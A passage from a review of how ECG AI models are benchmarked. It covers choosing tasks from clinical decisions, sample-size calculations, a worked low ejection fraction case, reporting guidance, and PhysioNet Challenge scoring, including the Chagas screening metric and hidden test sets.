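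ARISE provides the strongest trial evidence for waveform labels, but it depended on detecting heart attacks in progress, and the standard waveform benchmarks contain too few ECGs of such heart attacks to test this skill well. A model could therefore score highest on all three datasets and still miss a patient who needs an artery opened within the hour.

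## How to choose tasks for clinical AI evaluation

Most ECG benchmarks took their tasks from the labels in whatever data was available. A benchmark meant to guide clinical use should instead start from a decision that someone has to make about a patient.

### Seven steps from a decision to a score

1. Name the decision and the person who makes it. "Detect heart disease" is too vague. "Decide whether this patient needs an echocardiogram" makes clear who will use the output and what each kind of mistake costs.
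2. Describe the patients that person sees. Figures from a cardiology ward may be badly wrong for a village clinic, where fewer people have the disease and the cases are milder.
3. Choose a reference standard that can settle the question. A cardiologist who reads the trace can establish that a patient has atrial fibrillation, but not how well the heart pumps. Whoever assigns the label should not see the model's output first, because a high score could sway a borderline reading.
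4. Fix the time horizon. If the task is to detect present disease, the reference test should come within days or weeks of the ECG. If it is a forecast, researchers should state the period and leave out patients who already have the disease, so that detection does not count as prediction.
5. Choose the baseline to beat. It should be what the decision-maker would do without the model, using what is already in the patient's chart.
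6. Calculate how many positive cases the test needs, before collecting any data. With too few, even a large gap between two models could be chance.
7. Choose the metric that fits the action.

Two heart attack models in the review by Chen and colleagues show why the metric should depend on the clinical action. A model for ruling out heart attacks in emergency departments has an AUROC of 0.878. At its low-risk cut-off, its sensitivity was 99.6%, and 99.1% of the patients it classed as low risk were not having a heart attack. A model for finding blocked coronary arteries has an AUROC of 0.953, but at its cut-off it missed about a third of the blocked arteries, while raising a false alarm for only 0.4% of the other patients. The teams tested their models on different patients, so the two AUROCs aren't directly comparable, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs something like the rule-out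 model despite its lower AUROC.

The number of positive cases follows from a standard formula. If the model's sensitivity is p, and researchers want a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus w, they need about:

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / w)²

If a model's sensitivity is 80%, researchers need 62 positive cases for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, and 246 for plus or minus 5 points. With ten cases, the cut-off Berger and colleagues use for dropping a label, the interval is about plus or minus 25 points. Comparing two models usually takes more cases. If one model finds 85% of the positive cases, another finds 80%, and they disagree on 15%, researchers need about 460 positive cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

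### A worked case: low ejection fraction in primary care

Screening for a low ejection fraction is a good case to work through because the evidence for it is unusually strong. Chen and colleagues place it among the two uses of ECG models that have progressed furthest, along with the triage of heart attacks with a raised ST segment. (Their ordering is a judgement. One person screened the papers, and nobody formally assessed the risk of bias in each study.)

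A family doctor or nurse who has recorded an ECG for a routine reason decides whether to refer the patient for an echocardiogram. The patients are adults with no known heart failure, as in the EAGLE trial. A suitable reference standard is an ejection fraction of 40% or less on an echocardiogram, because heart failure drugs have the best evidence in that range. The echocardiogram should follow the ECG within about 30 days, because a new infarct or a change of treatment can alter the ejection fraction over a longer gap. The baseline is the referral decision the clinician would make without the AI, based on the patient's symptoms, history and perhaps an NT-proBNP blood test.

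Nobody knows exactly how common a low ejection fraction is in this group, since the doctors in EAGLE scanned fewer than one patient in five. If the prevalence is 2%, finding 246 positive cases would take about 12,300 patients, and finding 460 would take about 23,000, roughly the size of the whole EAGLE trial. Because the clinic can do only a limited number of scans, the most useful metric is the share of all patients with a low ejection fraction who get a scan, reported alongside the positive predictive value.

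Few research budgets would cover 23,000 echocardiograms. A cheaper design is to scan every patient the model flags and a random sample of the others. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 120 of those flagged have a low ejection fraction. The researchers also scan 1,000 of the 9,000 patients it did not flag and find five more cases. Each of those five represents nine patients, so the model missed about 45 cases, and its sensitivity is 120 out of 165, or 73%. Counting only the scanned patients would have given 120 out of 125, or 96%. The corrected figure depends on just five people, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

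Neither of the two best-known public datasets meets these requirements.

| Step | What the task needs | PTB-XL | EchoNext-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | refer for an echocardiogram or not | what an expert would write about the trace | close to the right one |
| Patients | primary care, no known heart failure | patients at 51 sites, 1989 to 1996 | patients whose doctors ordered a scan, mostly in emergency departments and wards |
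| Reference standard | ejection fraction on ultrasound | a reader's report | ejection fraction on ultrasound |
| Time horizon | scan within about 30 days | same moment | scan up to a year later, gap not given |
| Baseline | symptoms, history, blood test | age and sex | age, sex and five ECG measurements |
| Positive cases | 246 or more | none | over 900 in the test set |
| Metric | cases found within scanning capacity | not possible | possible, but for the wrong patients |

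PTB-XL fails at the reference standard, so nothing later in the procedure can rescue it for this purpose.

EchoNext-Mini comes much closer because it contains the measured ejection fractions, so researchers can move the cut-off from 45% to 40%, and it has plenty of positive cases. Its main weakness is its patient mix. In the test set, 17.7% of patients have an ejection fraction of 45% or less, so a far larger share of a model's alarms would be correct there than in a clinic where 2% of patients have the condition. Researchers could evaluate models on only the quarter of the test ECGs that come from outside emergency departments and wards, about 1,400 recordings, but a doctor had a reason to order a scan for those patients too. The dataset is reasonable for comparing models on this task, but it would give poor estimates of their performance in primary care.

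### What existing proposals cover

Berger and colleagues sort tasks by the source of the label and by whether they involve diagnosis or forecasting, and their reporting rules ask for per-label scores, confidence intervals, paired comparisons and enough test cases. Together these cover the reference standard, the number of cases and the metric well, but they leave out the clinical decision and the patients. The baseline is an untrained encoder rather than what a doctor would do without the model. Although an encoder has many uses, each task on which researchers test it can have its own decision, and the low ejection fraction case shows how much changes when they state that decision.

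The seven categories of Al-Masud and colleagues cover much more, but unevenly. Eleven of the 26 tasks are adult ECG interpretation, while all the evidence on heart structure comes from EchoNext-Mini. The patient characteristics category includes age and sex, which doctors do not need an ECG to find out. Predicting them may be a good test of what an embedding contains, but leading this category does not by itself make a model more useful in a clinic.

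Chen and colleagues come nearest to starting from a decision. They ask five questions about each application:

- What is the intended use?
- How reliable is the label?
- Does the model hold up with other populations, hospitals and devices?
- Can a clinician act on the output?
- Does using it improve workflow, decisions or patients' health?

The last three need studies of a finished model, so nobody can use them to score a new encoder. They are more useful for choosing benchmark tasks. On that basis, the strongest candidates are low ejection fraction and heart attacks with a raised ST segment, neither of which the three standard datasets test properly. Chen and colleagues consider valve disease, heart failure with a normal ejection fraction and long-term heart failure forecasts less mature. These can still be good benchmark tasks, since they might need better models, but a high score on them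 is further from a benefit to patients.

The proposals therefore fit together better than they compete. Chen's questions help to choose the tasks, and Berger's rules help to report the results.

### Guidance on reporting and bias

Medical statisticians have long worked on the same problem for prediction models, and two of their tools now cover machine learning. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what a paper about a prediction model should report. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging whether the study is likely to be biased.

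*Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied PROBAST+AI to prognostic models, describes how the tool works. Assessors answer 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its evaluation. Both sets cover participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and a "no" or "probably no" to any question flags a problem in that area. Assessors also use six items to judge whether the study applies to their own question.

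Several of the questions apply to ECG benchmarks. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, another review that used the tool, reports that assessors check whether each input would be available at the time of intended use. PULSE-HF, the heart failure model from Massachusetts General Hospital, takes earlier ejection fractions as input. That is sensible for patients under a cardiologist, but impossible for someone who has never had a scan. Assessors also check how and when researchers measured the outcome, whether the sample was large enough, and whether information leaked from the test data into training.

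Guidance only helps if papers contain the details it asks for. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies did not report calibration, cut-offs or safeguards against leakage, and the reviewers expected a full assessment with the new tool to mostly measure missing information. Berger and colleagues found similar gaps in their survey of ECG papers.

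Becker and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Their library has 60 measures of data quality, with decision trees for choosing the ones that suit a given use. They also point out that making a dataset more realistic, for instance by adding rare cases, can lower a model's average score while making the model more useful. A team that wants a high score therefore has a reason to avoid realistic data, which is one argument for letting somebody else choose the test set.

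### Partial credit for similar diagnoses

In the PhysioNet Challenges, outsiders choose the test set, and the organisers have tried several ways of building clinical value into the score. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, by Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, describes the 2020 Challenge, for which cardiologists assigned a reward to every pair of diagnoses. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns more if the predicted and true diagnoses have similar treatments or risks.

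For each recording, the scorer adds up the rewards for all pairs of a true label and a model output, then divides by the number of distinct diagnoses among the labels and outputs. The total is rescaled so that a perfect model scores 1 and a model that calls every ECG normal scores 0:

score = (model's total − total for always "normal") / (perfect total − total for always "normal")

The table shows the result for a dataset with a single recording, labelled atrial fibrillation.

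| Model's output | Reward | Distinct diagnoses | Credit | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter | 1.0 + 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Atrial flutter | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Abnormal T wave | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Sinus (normal) rhythm | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |

Atrial flutter is closely related to atrial fibrillation and carries a similar risk of stroke, so partial credit for it makes sense. The same credit is much harder to justify for "abnormal T wave", since a doctor who acted on that finding would not treat the stroke risk. The published rewards are rounded to one decimal, so the exact values may differ slightly.

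The rewards are also symmetric, so a model gets the same score for calling a patient with atrial fibrillation normal as for diagnosing atrial fibrillation in a healthy person, though the first mistake may lead to a stroke and the second to another ECG. Perez Alday and colleagues call their table "just one example" and say the right values depend on an institution's resources, patients and preferences. *MedTric*, which proposes a rival metric, adds that nobody can use the table outside the Challenge data without more input from experts.

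The weighting also did not change the endpoints. The 2020 organisers scored 27 of the 111 diagnoses in the data, partly because these were more likely to be recognisable from an ECG. In 2021 they scored 30 of 133, and *Will Two Do?* (Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, 2021) explains that the cardiologists chose conditions that a reader can diagnose accurately from the ECG alone. Such a score can distinguish serious misreadings of the trace from trivial ones, but it cannot show whether a model detects a weak heart.

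The 2022 Challenge, on heart sound recordings, used a more direct measure. According to *From theoretical models to practical deployment*, its scoring for abnormal outcomes used a cost function that included expert screening of the patients a model flagged, treatment, and a large cost for patients whose disease went untreated. Such a function can assign different costs to false alarms and missed patients, which suits medicine better, but someone still has to choose the cost of a missed patient.

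### Scoring under a limited number of tests

The 2025 Challenge is the clearest example so far of a benchmark built around a clinical decision. Chagas disease is a parasitic infection, spread mainly by insects in Latin America, that can damage the heart years later. Drugs can stop it early on, and an antibody blood test can detect it, but there are too few tests. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova et al., 2025) reports that many countries detect fewer than 1% of cases. The task in the Challenge was therefore to choose which patients should get the available tests.

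The organisers estimated that Brazil can test about 5% of people. Each model ranks all the patients, and its score is the share of infected patients who appear in the top 5% of the ranking:

score = infected patients in the top 5% / all infected patients

A random ranking scores 0.05 on average. Since only about 2% of the patients are infected, a perfect model could score 1. If several patients are tied at the edge of the top 5%, the model's score is the average over all ways of breaking the tie, according to the rules on PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* page.

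The hidden test data came from three Brazilian sources, all with blood test results, and PhysioNet (2025) ranked the teams by the mean of their three scores.

| Team | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| DlaskaLabMUI | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 0.283 |
| AIChagas | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.129 | 0.280 |

Biomed-Cardio built its winning entry on an ECG foundation model, and DlaskaLabMUI includes the developers of xECG. *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) describes the fifth-place entry, which scored 0.269. They pretrained their encoder to predict blood test results in MIMIC-IV, so using labels from a source other than the trace was at least competitive.

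ELSA-Brasil is the most important column, because Reyna and colleagues say it best resembles a national screening campaign. It has 13,739 people, of whom about 280 are infected, and the 5% limit allows 686 tests. With its score of 0.125, the winning model would find 35 infected people, compared with 14 for random testing. About one test in 20 would be positive, compared with one in 49 with random testing. That is a useful gain, even though 245 infected people would go untested.

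AIChagas scored 0.004 higher than the winner on ELSA-Brasil, a difference of one patient. ELSA-Brasil is the most relevant of the three test sets, but it cannot separate the top teams, and their final order comes largely from the other two.

The original studies behind those two had a far higher proportion of infected people than the general population, so the organisers copied the uninfected recordings, with added noise and other small changes, until only about 2% of recordings were positive. The REDS-II test set grew from 560 recordings to 13,720, and each of its 280 uninfected recordings now appears about 48 times. The top 5% holds 686 recordings. About 131 of the winner's were from infected patients, and copies of as few as a dozen uninfected recordings could have filled the rest. A model that happened to misjudge a dozen particular recordings would therefore lose many places, and adding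 copies does not reduce this uncertainty. The organisers could have avoided copying by weighting each uninfected recording or by reporting sensitivity at a fixed specificity, though the small number of recordings would still limit precision.

The public training data could also mislead a model. The large Brazilian collection, CODE-15%, has only the patients' own reports of whether they had Chagas disease. The other two datasets had more certain labels, but each contained only one class. All the recordings in SaMi-Trop came from infected Brazilians, and the organisers assumed that everyone in PTB-XL was uninfected because the patients lived in Europe. A model could therefore separate the two groups by recognising the ECG machines. *Predicting Chagas Disease from ECGs Using Simulator-Augmented DNN-Derived Abnormality Scores* describes an entry whose final classifier was trained on these two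 datasets. It scored 0.037 on the hidden validation data, below the 0.05 expected from chance. The entry may have had other problems, but one would expect this result from a classifier that had learned to recognise the dataset and not the disease.

The 5% rule also differs from clinical practice because it ranks the whole group at once, whereas a clinic sees patients one at a time and needs a fixed cut-off. Such a cut-off can select far more patients than intended, as it did in the Taiwanese trial that counted deaths. A future Challenge could ask teams to submit a cut-off and subtract points if it sends too many patients for testing.

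### Open data and hidden tests

Because PTB-XL is public, anyone can check a published score, but developers can also tune a model until it does well on the test set. Private data avoids this problem but makes the result impossible to repeat, as with the heart failure forecasts from Massachusetts General Hospital.

The PhysioNet Challenges offer a compromise, in which PhysioNet publishes the training data, keeps the validation and test data private, and runs the teams' code itself. In 2025 a team could have up to 15 entries scored on the validation set but only one on the test set, so nobody could improve a model by trial and error on the test set. Teams also had to submit their training code, and the organisers retrained every model from scratch.

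The results show that the test data should also come from a new hospital. In 2021, in the category for two-lead ECGs, the median score hardly changed between the validation and test recordings from sources that were also in the training data (0.012, within the noise). It was lower by 0.21 at one US hospital that was absent from the training data and by 0.080 at another. The highest overall score that year was 0.58, so 0.21 is a large loss. In 2025 the median went from 0.279 on the REDS-II validation data to 0.275 on the REDS-II test data, and to 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. (The paper prints the middle figure as 0.0275, but also describes the fall as 1.4%, which fits 0.275.)

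The size of the loss in 2020 is less clear. Perez Alday and colleagues report that scores fell by 47% on average between hidden recordings from a Chinese competition and those from Georgia in the US, and by another 57% at an undisclosed American institution. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (Reyna, Perez Alday and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper by the same organisers, reports that most teams did about 10% worse on the hidden test data than on the public training data. The two papers compare different pairs of datasets, which may explain some of the difference, but neither reconciles the figures.

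Hidden tests have drawbacks. Of the 1,317 entries to the 2025 Challenge, 760 failed to run, and only 65 of the 111 teams had an entry that the organisers could train and score. Outsiders cannot inspect the labels, and they don't know which patients the undisclosed institution serves, so they can't judge whether results from its data apply to their own hospital. These drawbacks are acceptable for a test that settles which model is better. Hospitals that cannot release data with echocardiograms or deaths could use the same arrangement, running other people's code on records they keep.

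### A broad benchmark or a small core

Lunelli and colleagues favour a broad range of tasks because they think a foundation model should cope with varied signals, patients and tasks. Berger and colleagues want researchers to emphasise a core set of clinically important labels, such as low ejection fraction. They want the research community to agree on this set so that nobody can pick the labels that make a new model look good.

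A broad benchmark can expose weaknesses nobody thought to look for, such as the inability of most foundation models to handle a whole night's recording. But the more tasks it includes, the more likely a model is to look better on at least one of them by chance. If researchers compare two equally good models on 26 independent tasks at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 74%. It would be sensible to base claims that one model is better than another on a handful of agreed endpoints, each with a named decision and enough positive cases, and to use the broad set for exploration.

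If the list of core endpoints is fixed, researchers will tune their models for it, and scores will rise faster than usefulness. This has partly happened already, since developers pretrained several ECG foundation models on datasets that later served as tests. BenchECG's rule against pretraining on the evaluation data is hard to enforce. The public training set of the 2021 Challenge includes all three standard datasets, and according to ECGBench's *physionet cinc challenge 2021* page, the records have new names, so nobody can spot the overlap from the identifiers. A team could pretrain on the collection without realising that it contains the test ECGs of three standard benchmarks.

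Changing the hidden test data regularly would help, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable. The PhysioNet Challenges change topic most years, so they show which methods won but give little information about long-term progress. A core benchmark could keep its endpoints, take its hidden test patients from a different hospital every year or two, and rerun a few old models on the new patients to keep scores comparable. Organisers should also retire a task when the best models have tied for some time and neither a larger test set nor cleaner labels can separate them.

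### Does the lesson hold outside ECGs?

Chest X-rays offer the closest comparison. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) examines the four large public datasets that much of the field relies on, with nearly 875,000 images in total. As in PTB-XL, the labels come from written reports on the same test that the model sees. But software extracted nearly all of them, and it made mistakes that a cardiologist's review would have caught. In one example, a radiologist wrote that the image showed nothing to suggest pneumonia, and the software labelled it as pneumonia.

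Two radiologists checked a sample of labels from two of the datasets and disagreed with many of the labels. Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven kinds of network on each dataset and tested them on the others. Performance fell substantially, most in AUPRC and F1. Both metrics depend on how common a disease is, so some of the fall may reflect differences between the patients rather than worse detection. More worryingly, a simple classifier could tell which dataset an image came from with almost perfect accuracy. Models can therefore use traces of a hospital's equipment as a shortcut, as they could with the Chagas training data.

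The remedy differs between radiology and cardiology. For a finding that is visible on the image, such as fluid around the lungs, a panel of radiologists could fix most of the problem by relabeling the test set. Relabeling by cardiologists would not work for ejection fraction, because they can't read it from an ECG. Pneumonia is an intermediate case, since doctors diagnose it from symptoms and blood tests as well as the image. For each label, researchers in both fields have to ask whether the expert's reading establishes the correct answer or is only evidence for it.

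Berger and colleagues expect their argument to apply to other signals from the body, but they tested it only on ECGs and note that the right endpoints depend on the type of test. The sleep-staging experiments on EEG recordings support the use of untrained baselines but provide no evidence about endpoints. Specialists define sleep stages largely by what the recording looks like, so an expert's reading is the right reference standard for sleep staging, but it would not be for predicting whether a patient will develop dementia.
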